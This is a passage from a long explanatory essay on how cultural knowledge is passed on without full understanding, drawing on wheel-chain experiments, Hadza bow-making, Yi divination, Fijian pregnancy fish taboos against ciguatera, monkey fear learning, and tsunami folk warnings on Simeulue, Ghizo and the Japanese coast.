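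In Gothenburg, Högberg and colleagues also removed the "no difference" option. Scores on the ten pairs rose only slightly and were unrelated to the speed of the wheels people had built. However, the written theories improved over the first four positions in the chain, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the original test was flawed because students practised building wheels but were then tested on comparing them. Their own measure has a weakness too, because everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory and may have written a better one partly by borrowing from it.

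All three laboratories found that the wheels improved, but they disagree about how much people learned along the way. It is also unclear whether better understanding led to faster wheels or people learned more from seeing faster wheels. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, takes the view that people need only copy successful solutions selectively. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes a rival account in which people use reasoning to reconstruct what they inherit, and so converge on the best design. The Lille students could have done some of both, but their test scores show that people can come close to the best design while misjudging many simple comparisons between wheels.

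### What Hadza bow-makers know

A study in Tanzania asked similar questions of people who depend on the tool they make. The Hadza get most of their meat by hunting with bows. Boys as young as three copy their elders' bow-making, and over 95% of the men own a bow. A bow-maker has to balance many properties, such as the bow's power and noise.

Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021), in *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, compared Hadza bow-makers' beliefs with the results of engineering research. Harris and Wood spent several months with the Hadza and interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps (Arizona State University, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). They asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. One question was whether an arrow would go faster, slower or at the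 same speed if the bow took more strength to draw, and another was about a larger gap between the string and the inside of the bow.

The bow-makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom rather than an effort to maximize performance. Harris and colleagues found no statistical evidence that some individuals knew much more than the rest, or that older men understood more than younger ones. If men worked out the mechanics through long experience, one would expect the older men to know more.

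The interviews may have missed knowledge the men use without putting it into words. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanics of archery among Hadza hunter-gatherers*, found that Hadza archers drew their bows with similar force for targets at 15 and 30 metres, and with slightly more at 50. This suggests they change the angle of the arrow for nearer targets and may pull harder for distant ones. An archer could do this well and still struggle to explain it. The interviews also could not show what earlier bow-makers knew, some of whom may have understood a feature that their descendants now copy as custom.

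In *Cultural evolution* (2021), his published comment on the study, Henrich wrote that the results suggest sophisticated technology can evolve without "complete causal understanding". This is a weaker claim than that understanding plays no part, and the evidence supports it better. Harris similarly said that the cognitive and cultural explanations are compatible.

### Why useless practices also survive

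If people can keep a good practice without knowing why it works, they can presumably keep a useless one too. Hong and Henrich (2021) studied this in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices* by looking at divination, the use of magic to discover hidden facts or predict the future. Among the Yi of southwestern China, a diviner may stir an egg yolk into a bowl of water and read the bubbles to decide which animal a sick person should sacrifice. A doubtful client can have a second diviner check the answer by burning a sheep's shoulder blade and reading the cracks. If the cracks are unfavourable, the client repeats the whole procedure until they are favourable. This only compares one diviner's reading with another's, and both can be wrong, even though the procedure looks like careful testing.

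Many anthropologists think divination has other purposes, such as calming people, settling disputes or supporting rulers. Hong and Henrich agree that it can do these things but argue that most of them depend on people believing the answers. Greek generals repeated divinations before important military decisions, even though a general who only wanted to encourage his troops would have stopped at the first good omen. When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64% of the time, and only 9% said never. Villagers compared a diviner's failure to a doctor's wrong diagnosis, so one failure did not discredit the method.

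Hong and Henrich then used a computer to simulate how people could come to overestimate such a practice. Each simulated person's belief consists of two numbers, α for evidence that the practice works and β for evidence that it does not. The person's estimate of how often it works is α/(α + β). People start with a prior belief, which may come from intuition or their culture's worldview. They then add evidence from what they hear from others, what they see others do and what happens to them. They do not ask whether the practice does better than chance, so they count a patient who would have recovered anyway as a success.

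Selective reporting and prior trust can make a useless ritual seem effective. Suppose 20 sick people perform a ritual that has no effect. Six recover anyway and 14 do not, so the apparent success rate should be 6/20, or 30%. But people mention every recovery and only half the failures. A newcomer therefore hears of 6 successes and 7 failures, which gives 6/13, or 46%. If she also grew up trusting the ritual as much as if she had already seen 8 successes and 2 failures, her estimate becomes (6 + 8)/(13 + 10), or 61%.

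More evidence would correct the error from her prior belief, but not the error from the missing failures. With 2,000 patients and the same proportions, she would hear of 600 successes and 700 failures. Her prior belief would hardly matter, but her estimate would still be about 46%, because the number of missing failures would grow in proportion. In a real community, prior beliefs can also last, since each generation starts with them again. In one set of simulations, where the practice worked 10% of the time, the average final belief rose from 11% to 34% as Hong and Henrich strengthened the prior belief in its favour.

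Failures might go unmentioned because diviners have a reputation to protect, people tend to remember cases that fit their beliefs, and publicly doubting an accepted practice can seem like breaking a rule.

People can also mistake others' desperation for confidence. If recovery is worth ten times the cost of a ritual, it makes sense to perform one with more than a 10% chance of working. Neighbours see nearly everyone performing it and may conclude that everyone believes in it. This had a smaller effect in the simulation. With the benefit at ten times the cost, the average belief was 14.5%, compared with a true rate of 10%. With the benefit at five times the cost, few people performed the ritual, others took this as evidence against it, and the average fell to 9.2%.

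The simulation shows that these mechanisms could keep a useless practice going, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes among the Yi. Even a safe ritual can do harm. Local doctors told the researchers that traditional healing often delays medical treatment until the illness is more dangerous, for example after appendicitis has become acute.

### Where copying stops helping

The students with the wheel had an advantage over the Yi villagers, because a computer timed every try and passed on the last two results, good or bad. Villagers learn the outcome of a ritual slowly, and some illnesses clear up by themselves, which makes it hard to tell whether the ritual worked. Clinical trials address this by counting failures and comparing treated patients with untreated ones. Without that comparison, people can easily credit a useless practice with preventing a rare danger. If a flood comes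 once in 50 years on average, a yearly ritual against floods will seem to work in 49 years out of 50.

Even a practice that people have refined with good feedback may fail when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works can keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but will often need that knowledge to adapt the technique to a new situation.

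Nobody tried reversing the track so that the wheel had to roll to the left, but the physics suggests what would happen. One of the best arrangements in Lille had the top and right weights far out. On the reversed track, this would put the balance point on the uphill side, and the wheel would start to roll up the slope. A student who had only copied the arrangement would have no warning, while one who understood it would swap the left and right weights before the first try. A student with the half-true theory about keeping weights near the axle would probably build a balanced wheel, which rolls either way, and so avoid the problem without foreseeing it.

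Reversing the track would be a distribution shift, the kind of change Yudkowsky fears will invalidate early lessons about AI. The students could have recovered within a few tries, because a wheel that rolls the wrong way hurts nobody. But a cook whose usual method fails on roots grown during a drought may not find out until one of her children can no longer walk.

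## Fijian fish taboos: obeying a warning few people have tested

In some Fijian villages, women avoid certain sea animals while pregnant or breastfeeding because they have learned that eating them could harm the baby. They cannot easily check this. A cook can taste whether cassava is still bitter, but nobody can tell a poisonous reef fish from a safe one without a laboratory test, and most fish of the forbidden kinds are safe to eat.

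Joseph Henrich, whose account of cassava Mercier and Morin disputed, studied these taboos with Natalie Henrich in three villages on Yasawa Island. Each village had 100 to 250 people, who grew yams and cassava and got most of their protein from reef fish. Henrich and Henrich (2010) argue in *The evolution of cultural adaptations* that the taboos developed over generations as protection against ciguatera, the most common form of fish poisoning.

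### Ciguatera and the forbidden species

A single-celled organism that lives on seaweed produces the ciguatera toxins. The toxins build up along the food chain, so the most dangerous fish tend to be large predators. Victims suffer vomiting, diarrhoea, aching joints and tingling skin. Many also confuse hot and cold, and villagers recalled that cool water felt burning hot when they washed. The poisoning seldom kills, but the toxins can harm a fetus and pass to an infant through breast milk.

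Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% had had fish poisoning at least once. Those people had been poisoned an average of 2.1 times, and the worst symptoms lasted about a week.

Fijian interviewers asked 70 mothers what they avoided during pregnancy and 61 what they avoided while breastfeeding. The interview included a checklist of 17 foods, which Henrich and Henrich chose with the help of published research on marine toxins. The checklist had three highly toxic kinds of fish (moray eel, barracuda and rock cod), two moderately toxic animals (shark and sea turtle), and ordinary foods such as yams and fruit. For each of the five toxic animals, at least 87% of the women said it was taboo during pregnancy. Fewer than 5% avoided yams, cassava or fruit.

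The table shows the share of women who reported a taboo on some of the less toxic or harmless animals.

| Animal | Pregnancy | Breastfeeding | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea turtle | 90% | 30% | Moderate |
| Shark | 87% | 52% | Moderate |
| Octopus | 37% | 13% | None known |
| Porcupine fish | 20% | 7% | Safe if prepared with skill |
| Freshwater eel | 19% | 5% | None known |

A checklist can suggest answers, so the interviewers first asked the women to list taboo foods unprompted. According to Henrich and Henrich's *Electronic Supplementary Information* (2010), these lists added red snapper, another highly toxic fish, and included none of the seven kinds that villagers speared most often. Many women also named a category called "sliced fish", meaning any fish so big that people cut it up with a bush knife. Size is a sensible guide to ciguatera, and a woman can use it without knowing about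 food chains.

The women were giving up a good deal of food. Moray eels and turtles are prized catches, and the taboo species made up 17.3% by weight of the fish the researchers recorded from a year of spear-fishing trips.

The match between taboos and toxins is striking, but it is based on published findings about each species from other places. The researchers did not test fish from the Yasawa reefs, and the toxins vary with place and time. People in other parts of Fiji make finer distinctions. *Local and Traditional Ecological Knowledge of Fish Poisoning in Fiji* records that people in Kadavu consider one species of moray poisonous during the season of an edible seaworm, and another potentially poisonous all year. A seasonal rule lets people eat more fish, but somebody has to notice the pattern, and a mistake about the season could make a pregnant woman ill.

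### How much poisoning the taboos prevent

The best way to measure the benefit would be to compare women who kept the taboos with women who ignored them. Nearly everyone reported keeping them, so Henrich and Henrich instead compared women with themselves at different times of life. They used the recollections of 75 mothers with a total of 269 pregnancies.

When the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, they had 0.070 poisonings a year, or about one every 14 years. The rate was 0.043 during pregnancy and 0.027 during breastfeeding. Many women find the smell of fish disgusting in the first three months of pregnancy and avoid all fish, which would lower the rate even without a taboo. Henrich and Henrich therefore calculated a separate rate for the last 28 weeks of pregnancy, which was 0.048. That is about 30% below the rate when the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding, and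 the breastfeeding rate is about 60% below it.

The women had spent an average of 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding. If the taboos caused the whole difference, they prevented about 7 poisonings during pregnancy and 20 during breastfeeding for every 100 women.

Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something other than the taboos may have lowered the rates. Women kept fewer taboos while breastfeeding than while pregnant, yet had fewer poisonings, even though, as Henrich and Henrich point out, they needed more food while breastfeeding and craved fish. Dropping the taboos on shark and turtle cannot have made women safer, though it may have made little difference, since none of the 43 people who named the fish behind their latest poisoning blamed either animal. Henrich and Henrich suggest that a woman's resistance to toxins improves after she gives birth. The difference between the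 two periods could also be chance, because the rates imply only about nine poisonings in each across the whole sample.

The benefit to babies is also inferred. Medical reports show that ciguatera can harm a fetus, but nobody compared the health of Fijian children whose mothers had eaten the forbidden fish with that of children whose mothers had not. There is good evidence that the women avoid the right species, weaker evidence that this is why they have fewer poisonings, and only indirect evidence of how much their children benefit.

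### Who teaches the rules, and what reasons they give

When asked how they had learned the taboos, 77% of the women mentioned their mothers, 61% their grandmothers and 37% their mothers-in-law. Only 4% mentioned direct experience, and all of them had also learned from other people. In two of the villages, nearly a quarter mentioned *yalewa vuku*, or "wise women", whom people respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. The villagers largely agreed on who these women were, and one received 60 nominations. Henrich and Henrich think this prestige-biased copying keeps the rules accurate. If daughters learned only from their mothers, small errors would accumulate over generations, but a few women who check with a respected expert can correct them.

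In the third village, Bukama, nobody mentioned wise women. About three-quarters of the adults worked at a luxury hotel, and Henrich and Henrich suspected that people had begun to admire business success more than traditional knowledge. If so, they predicted, Bukama's taboos would drift away from the toxic species over the next few generations.

The women agreed about the rules far more than about the reasons. Some said that a mother who ate shark would have a baby with "rough skin", and that moray eel would give it "smelly joints". Many did not know what would happen, because they had never known anyone to eat the fish while pregnant. A few said nothing would happen. About two-thirds of mothers could name a case or two of a broken taboo harming a baby, but many were retelling the same few incidents, and the researchers found no cases for most of the forbidden species. Women seem to learn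 the taboos before they hear the stories.

Most of the women said people would be angry with a mother who broke a taboo. They expected someone to scold her and probably explain that she could hurt the baby, but no one suggested a harsher punishment.

A woman who tested the taboo would probably be misled. If she ate everything throughout a nine-month pregnancy and ran the same risk as at other times, her chance of poisoning would be about 5%. About 19 in 20 such women would have no trouble and might conclude that the taboo was superstition. Even a woman who was poisoned might have a healthy baby. In a village of 200 people, it could take many years of broken taboos before anyone saw a pattern.

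The origin of the taboos is therefore hard to explain. Villagers know that barracuda, moray, snapper and rock cod sometimes poison adults, and people could reasonably have decided that pregnant women should be especially careful with these fish. That would not explain the taboos on shark and turtle, which villagers do not class as poisonous fish. The rules may be old, because an ethnographer in the early 1930s recorded a pregnancy taboo on "sliced fish", including turtles and morays, at the opposite end of Fiji. On Tikopia, another Pacific island, archaeological remains suggest that settlers ate morays for a long time and then stopped. Today the islanders consider morays taboo for everyone.

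### Taboos on harmless food

Some women also avoided safe food. Henrich and Henrich think that those who avoided freshwater eels had extended the taboo on morays, which look similar. Interviews with 55 adults confirmed that villagers saw the two eels as alike. The women who avoided freshwater eels also agreed less with the majority about the other foods on the list (87% agreement, compared with 93%), as expected if they had received less consistent advice and guessed the rest.

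Octopus may have aroused suspicion because it is hard to classify. Of 140 adults, 44% called octopus and squid a kind of fish and 39% called them another kind of animal, while over 90% agreed that sharks and morays were fish. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test whether animals that are hard to classify attract taboos more easily. About a fifth of the women avoided meat from land animals, nearly always pork.

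A woman who breaks the taboo on either octopus or moray will probably still have a healthy baby, so individual women will find it very hard to learn which of the two rules is useful.

Chance illnesses can seem to confirm a useless rule. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences*, a study of pregnant women in the Eastern Cape of South Africa, describes taboos on fish, potatoes and peaches. Researchers have not established that these foods cause the harms people attribute to them, but some women blamed ringworm and other childhood illnesses on mothers who had eaten the foods. Religion can make a rule even harder to question. According to the review *Food taboos*, people who believe that a taboo comes from God may consider it blasphemy even to ask the reason for it.

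### How monkeys catch a fear of snakes

Interviews in a village cannot isolate what people learned from others. Psychologists have isolated this kind of learning in rhesus monkeys. Monkeys that grew up in the wild are usually terrified of snakes, while monkeys raised in a laboratory are not, so a researcher can watch a laboratory monkey learn the fear from a wild one.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They filmed two monkeys reacting in terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the film so that the same reactions appeared to be responses to either a small toy snake or artificial flowers.

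Twenty-two laboratory-raised monkeys each watched one of the two versions in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after these sessions, the researchers put food behind a toy snake or artificial flowers and timed how long each monkey took to reach over for it. At first both groups took the food quickly. After the films, the monkeys that had seen fear of snakes hesitated much longer at the toy snakes and showed more signs of distress, such as retreating to the back of the cage. The monkeys that had seen fear of flowers still reached over the flowers without hesitation.

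In a second experiment with 20 other monkeys, the observers learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit, so the difference was not just between animals and plants. The flowers were also noticeable enough to learn from, since monkeys in earlier work had learned to use flowers as a signal for food about as quickly as they learned to use toy snakes.

The usual explanation is preparedness, the idea that natural selection has left animals ready to learn certain fears quickly because those dangers threatened their ancestors. The monkeys were not born afraid of snakes, but they learned to fear them from very little evidence. In a separate study, Mineka and Cook found a significant fear of snakes after one session of watching. One of the two monkeys in the 1989 films had grown up in a laboratory and learned her fear by watching another monkey, so the observers were partly learning from second-hand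 fear. They were also learning to fear a piece of rubber, and they lost food as a result.

Human children seem less selective. Experimenters have made children more afraid of snakes, unfamiliar marsupials and flowers by pairing each with pictures of frightened faces. The fear of snakes was no stronger than the fear of marsupials and lasted no longer.

### What children remember about dangerous animals

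The anthropologists Clark Barrett and James Broesch studied how well children remember spoken warnings. They worked with young children in Los Angeles, who are very unlikely to meet a dangerous animal, and with Shuar children in the Ecuadorian Amazon, where such animals are common. According to Bang Science's *Fear and Learning in Los Angeles* (2012), the children saw photographs of 16 animals, such as Tasmanian devils and Komodo dragons, that varied in diet and in whether they were dangerous.

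According to Henrich and Henrich's summary of Barrett's work, children in both places remembered whether an unfamiliar animal was dangerous better than they remembered its name or what it ate. The Los Angeles children could hardly have learned to do this by meeting predators, but they may have learned it partly from stories and films, where dangerous animals get most of the attention. When researchers also tested food and manufactured objects, children in both populations again learned about danger best. The advantage was largest for animals and smallest for objects.

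A newer experiment suggests that experience can have much of the same effect on memory as evolution. Lhoste, Bonin and colleagues (2026), in *The “what” and “where” of the threat superiority effect in children’s memory*, had 88 French children aged 5 to 10 play a picture-matching game, then asked them without warning to recall as many pictures as they could. Even the five-year-olds remembered dangerous animals better than harmless ones. From about age eight, children were also better at remembering where the threatening pictures had been.

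But the children recalled modern threats such as guns better than ancient ones such as tornadoes, although they rated the two groups as equally dangerous. Our distant ancestors had no guns to fear, so the children must have learned from other people that guns matter. Lhoste and colleagues also found that memory was related to how emotionally intense the pictures were. A warning about a new kind of danger may therefore be as memorable as one about a snake if it frightens people. Rock cod doesn't look frightening, and Fijian women learn to avoid it mainly because their relatives tell them to and would be angry if they didn't.

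### Why people keep avoiding things that are safe

People who readily accept warnings will accept some false ones. In *Mechanisms of social avoidance learning* (2015), Björn Lindström and Andreas Olsson used computer simulations and four experiments on a total of 120 people to study what happens after they do.

Karolinska Institutet's *Psychological explanation to how traditions are created* (2015) reports that participants felt an unpleasant electric shock, then chose between two pictures, A and B, 20 times. The researchers told them that a wrong choice would bring another shock, but neither picture led to one. Before choosing, participants watched a video of someone who always picked A, without seeing the consequences. They picked A more than 95% of the time. When the researchers offered a chance of winning cinema tickets instead of threatening a shock, people copied the video only 60%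 of the time.

Lindström and Olsson explain this by two mechanisms. People copy others when they feel threatened, and they find it rewarding when the threatened punishment does not arrive. Someone who picks A and feels no shock is relieved and picks A again. But she would have felt no shock whether B was dangerous or harmless, so she learns nothing about B no matter how often she picks A. She can learn that B is safe only by choosing it, and each time she feels relief after picking A, she becomes less likely to do so.

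The researchers then tested whether the habit could persist without the people who started it. Ten participants watched the original video, ten more watched choices made by someone in the first group, and so on for five generations. The fifth generation still picked A 95% of the time. Lindström suggested that a community could maintain a pointless food taboo in the same way, with disapproval as the punishment.

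Laboratory generations are short, and the participants had much less reason to try B than a hungry person has to try a forbidden fish. People also copied less when copying failed to protect them, following the video less than 70% of the time in an experiment with arbitrary punishments. However, in a later study reported by Karolinska Institutet (2019), people who had learned from a film or spoken information that a picture was "dangerous" kept avoiding it even though this brought them more shocks. Second-hand warnings influenced their choices as strongly as first-hand experience did.

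Social pressure may matter more than copying in maintaining such traditions. In *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, Manning, Thompson and Morgan (2024) predict that lasting differences between cultures depend on people reinforcing each other's norms rather than on a tendency to follow the majority. The angry neighbours on Yasawa would be an example. They discourage a woman from eating moray, but would do so just as effectively with something harmless if enough of them believed it was dangerous.

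Other villagers partly test the Fijian taboos, which apply only to pregnant and breastfeeding women. They eat moray, barracuda and rock cod and sometimes fall ill, so each generation sees fresh evidence of which fish are poisonous. They also eat octopus without getting ciguatera from it, yet more than a third of pregnant women still avoid it. A woman could reasonably worry that octopus might harm her fetus, since a fetus is generally more delicate than an adult, and nobody in the village can show her that it is safe as long as pregnant women avoid it.

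## Tsunamis: remembering a danger that returns after generations

Fijian villagers get new evidence about poisonous fish in every generation, but a coast may go a century without a tsunami. A tsunami is a series of waves that usually follows an undersea earthquake, and the first wave can reach nearby shores within minutes. A tsunami warning therefore has to outlast everyone who saw the last tsunami, and people have to act on it correctly the first time they need it.

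### The smong of 1907

On 4 January 1907 a tsunami struck Simeulue, an Indonesian island less than 100 kilometres off the west coast of Sumatra. Nobody knows how many people it killed. Islanders say up to 70% of the population died, and describe bodies in the tops of coconut palms and in hills several kilometres inland.

Their word for such a wave is *smong*, from Devayan, one of the island's languages. *Indigenous knowledge management to enhance community resilience to tsunami risk* (Rahman, Sakurai and Munadi, 2017) includes a translated smong lyric. It describes a village sinking under a giant wave after an earthquake, then tells listeners to hurry to a higher place if a strong earthquake comes and the sea goes down. People learned about smong from family, elders and community events. Mohd Riswan, born about 45 years after the disaster, remembers his father telling him smong stories at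 bedtime (Pulitzer Center, *Some People on Indonesia’s Simeulue Island Relied on Folklore*, 2024).

On 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake began about 40 kilometres from the northern tip of the island. McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues visited three times afterwards to measure the waves' effects and interview survivors (*Smong*, 2006). Everyone they interviewed knew about the 1907 tsunami and knew to run to the hills after significant shaking that lasted about a minute or more.

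The village of Langi, on the north coast, had the least time, with the wave arriving eight minutes after the shaking stopped. It was 10 to 15 metres high and left only the concrete foundations of the houses. None of the roughly 800 villagers died, because they had already reached ground 30 metres above the sea. Elsewhere on the island, people had about 20 minutes on average, enough to go two kilometres to the ridges. The waves in the more populous south averaged 3 metres but still destroyed whole villages.

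Local officials on Simeulue counted 7 tsunami deaths in a population of 78,128, or about 1 in 11,000. A higher United Nations figure, 35, includes people killed by the earthquake, and 22 of those deaths were in the district around the capital, Sinabang, which the tsunami did not flood. Gaillard, Clavé and colleagues, in *Ethnic groups' response to the 26 December 2004 earthquake and tsunami* (2008), give 44 deaths for Simeulue and about 170,000 for the northern tip of Sumatra. Even 44 deaths would be about 1 in 1,800 islanders.

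### Hills, shaking and a war on the mainland

Jantang, on the mainland coast of Aceh province, was 225 kilometres from the epicentre. The first wave arrived 20 minutes after the shaking stopped, so people there had more than twice as long to escape as people in Langi. By some reports, well over half of the roughly 10,000 inhabitants died.

Survivors in Jantang heard what sounded like gunshots or explosions from the direction of the sea. Separatist rebels were fighting the Indonesian army in the area, and people usually stayed indoors when they heard shooting. McAdoo and colleagues spoke to four survivors, none of whom had known about tsunamis or connected the earthquake with danger from the sea.

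Simeulue had advantages besides its smong story. Hills stood close to many of its villages, and most of the waves were lower than at Jantang, where one left a refrigerator 19 metres above sea level. Even people in Jantang who recognized the danger might have been afraid to flee to hills where rebels were known to live. A smong story would probably have saved fewer lives in Jantang than it did on Simeulue.

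The wave at Langi destroyed every house, and the hills saved the villagers only because they left within minutes. People in Jantang had also felt the earthquake, but many stayed indoors, so strong shaking doesn't explain why the Langi villagers left. Gaillard and colleagues surveyed two mainland cities, Banda Aceh and Meulaboh, and likewise found that people had not expected a wave.

Interviews with survivors can exaggerate how many people knew what to do, because those who knew were more likely to live. This bias hardly matters on Simeulue, where almost everyone survived. It strengthens the contrast with Jantang, where even the survivors had not known what to do. Four interviews are too few to describe a whole town, but together with the surveys they make it likely that the story is the main reason the islanders left so quickly. Leaving quickly was enough to save them because they had hills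 to climb.

### Two communities on one island

A tsunami in the Solomon Islands on 2 April 2007 allows a closer comparison, between two communities on the same island. The magnitude 8.1 earthquake struck about 40 kilometres from Ghizo and was the first above magnitude 7 in the area since the early 20th century. According to *Resilience*, a paper on Ghizo's recovery, the waves reached the island within five minutes, roughly ten minutes before the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii issued a warning.

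The tsunami killed 33 people on Ghizo. Two belonged to the Melanesian majority, whose ancestors had lived in the Solomon Islands for thousands of years. The other 31 were Gilbertese, whose families had come from the atolls of Kiribati between the 1950s and the 1970s. Since Melanesians far outnumbered the Gilbertese, the Gilbertese death rate must have been at least 15 times as high.

McAdoo, who also studied this tsunami, attributed the difference largely to inherited knowledge. He and his co-authors compared Titiana, the Gilbertese village where the most people died, with neighbouring Pailongge, a Melanesian village where no one died. Both stand on flat land with hills behind. The atolls of Kiribati mostly rise only one to three metres above the sea, so the migrants' ancestors had no hills to run to and no reason to pass on such a rule.

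*Why Disaster Subcultures Matter* (2021), a study based on fieldwork on Ghizo between 2011 and 2013, identifies several differences that this explanation leaves out.

The researchers worked in two Melanesian villages, one of them Pailongge, and two Gilbertese ones.

| Village | Community | Way to higher ground | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pailongge | Melanesian | Footpaths to hillside gardens | 0 |
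| Saegeraghi | Melanesian | Hard to reach, so villagers climbed a large banyan tree | 0 |
| Niu Manra | Gilbertese | Hills nearby, but no path up | 8 |
| Nusa Baruka | Gilbertese | One path inland, with most houses on stilts over the reef | 10 |

The Gilbertese lived mainly by fishing and spent much of their time on the shore, so they had further to run. The Melanesians regularly walked uphill to their gardens, on paths that nobody had designed as escape routes. Of the 18 people who died in the two Gilbertese villages, 13 were children under ten, who may have been unable to escape alone even if the adults knew what to do.

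Distance cannot be the whole explanation, because Niu Manra was closer to high ground than Saegeraghi. One villager in Saegeraghi recalled that everybody was up in the banyan tree, including a woman with a three-day-old baby. But four villages are too few to separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of paths, houses and daily work.

Knowledge of tsunamis came from several sources. Of 14 Melanesians who discussed what they had known beforehand, seven had learned about tsunamis through their relatives or community. Several had ancestors from other islands, such as Simbo and Makira. They had not told many people before 2007, but they spread the warning quickly once the sea began to behave strangely. Others had watched a video about the 2004 tsunami a few weeks earlier, and three people said it influenced what they did. Near Pailongge, a foreign surfer who remembered 2004 saw water draining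 from the reef and shouted at people to run. Some of the knowledge that saved the Melanesian villagers therefore came from a tsunami less than three years earlier, on the other side of Indonesia.

Lauer's *Sensing Disaster* reports that nearly everyone on Simbo fled in time, although they had never experienced a tsunami. Ten people there still died. Knowing what to do improves people's chances, but a large enough wave can still catch some of them.

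### Japan's stones and sea walls

Tsunamis had struck the Tohoku coast of northeastern Japan much more recently than Simeulue. Ando and his co-authors cite figures of 22,915 tsunami deaths there in 1896, 3,064 in 1933 and 110 in 1960.

Hundreds of stone markers along Japan's coasts warn of past tsunamis, and the oldest are almost 600 years old, according to the Long Now Foundation. The one in the village of Aneyoshi warns against building homes below it. Villagers put it up after the 1933 tsunami, just above the highest point the water had reached. Atlas Obscura reports that only four residents were left by then, and they moved uphill for good. The village escaped the tsunamis of 1960 and 2011, and its children still learn about the stones in school.

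The people of Aneyoshi had failed to learn from an earlier disaster. The 1896 tsunami devastated the village, but 37 years later people were again living within reach of the sea. Moving uphill permanently is a much greater sacrifice than running uphill once, especially for people who fish.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami left about 18,500 people dead or missing. Communities remembered the earlier disasters and had built breakwaters and held evacuation drills. *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities* (Ando, Ishida and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with 150 survivors. The first official warning underestimated the wave, and 40% of them never received it because the earthquake had cut power and communications. Some people delayed leaving to check on their families. The researchers concluded that most residents might have survived if they had acted as soon as the strong shaking stopped,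 as people did on Simeulue.

Past experience made some people less careful. Officials had issued 16 tsunami alerts in the four years before the 2011 tsunami, but the people interviewed had seen only small or negligible waves, Live Science reported. About half of the local residents over 55 had also lived through the 1960 tsunami, which was much smaller and so a poor guide to the one in 2011. People aged 65 and over died at four times the rate of other age groups, according to *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities*. Misplaced confidence may have contributed, but many older people would have struggled to escape quickly in any case.

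Sea walls could add to this confidence. In a University of Tokyo study of survivors' accounts, reported by the journalist Carolyn Crist, people were less likely to evacuate promptly if the local wall was higher than the forecast wave. A forecast that was too low could make a wall look high enough. However, Jeremy Bricker, drawing on a statistical study of past tsunamis that he co-wrote, told Tohoku University that walls may have encouraged some people to build in dangerous places but probably did not increase deaths. Both findings could be true if the walls held back or slowed enough water to offset the later departures.

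The high death toll does not mean that Japan's precautions were useless. In 1896 the tsunami killed about two-thirds of the people in one village, Toni. In 2011 the worst-hit municipality lost about 13% of the people in its flooded area. It is harder to tell how much the stones and stories contributed to this improvement. Sato and Imamura (2020) noted in *Tsunami Disaster Tradition before the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake* that nobody had yet measured how much such traditions reduced casualties.

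### Why quiet years mislead

Suppose a coast has a 1% chance of a dangerous tsunami each year. The chance of 30 years in a row without one is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, so a 30-year-old who has always lived there will probably never have seen one.

Her neighbours can add little to her experience, because even a thousand people on one beach have all watched the same sea for the same 30 years. In a village that eats cassava, by contrast, each household is a separate chance to notice poisoning. An older neighbour who remembers 90 years helps more, but there is still about a 40% chance that he has never seen a tsunami. People from elsewhere help most. If ten coasts each have an independent 1% risk a year, the chance that at least one has had a tsunami in the past 30 years is about 95%. Real tsunamis often hit several coasts at once, which makes this advantage smaller, but it still helps explain why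 families from other islands were so valuable on Ghizo.

People also tend to give rare events too little weight when they learn about them from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 100 students in Haifa, Israel. In one problem, students chose between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an expected loss of 3.2 points.

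Some students read a description of these odds. Others had to discover them by pressing two buttons that showed free sample outcomes, until they felt ready to choose for real money. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from samples.

The main reason was that the students stopped sampling early. Across the six problems, they typically took about 15 samples per problem, or around seven from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss has about a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than the odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

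Recent samples also had more influence than earlier ones. The average outcomes in the second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of the final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so it can lose influence even on someone who has experienced it.

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is a mistake in judgement. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's argument that people simply see too few rare events in small samples, but think this is only part of the explanation. Whichever explanation is right, the result is much the same for someone who has never seen a tsunami. The experiment involved losses of less than a dollar, so it cannot show how strongly people would react to a danger of death, but the Japanese interviews suggest that uneventful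 experience can mislead people about deadly dangers too.

A story like smong is more like the written odds, because it tells people about an outcome missing from their own experience. Hertwig and colleagues note that people who read descriptions tend to give rare events too much weight. That would cost a gambler money, but it does little harm when the precaution against a possible tsunami is only an hour on a hill.

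### What made the warning work

The smong story exists because some people survived the 1907 tsunami and could describe it. If the wave had killed everyone on the island, no one there could have warned the next generation. But the survivors did not have to be local, as the video on Ghizo showed.

People also needed a sign they could recognize without help. On Simeulue the ground shook, but people in Sri Lanka, the Maldives and Somalia did not feel the 2004 earthquake, so a rule about shaking could not have warned them. The waves took hours to reach those countries, so an official warning system could have saved many lives there. At Langi an official warning would have come too late, because scientists would have needed at least ten minutes to analyse the data and predict a tsunami.

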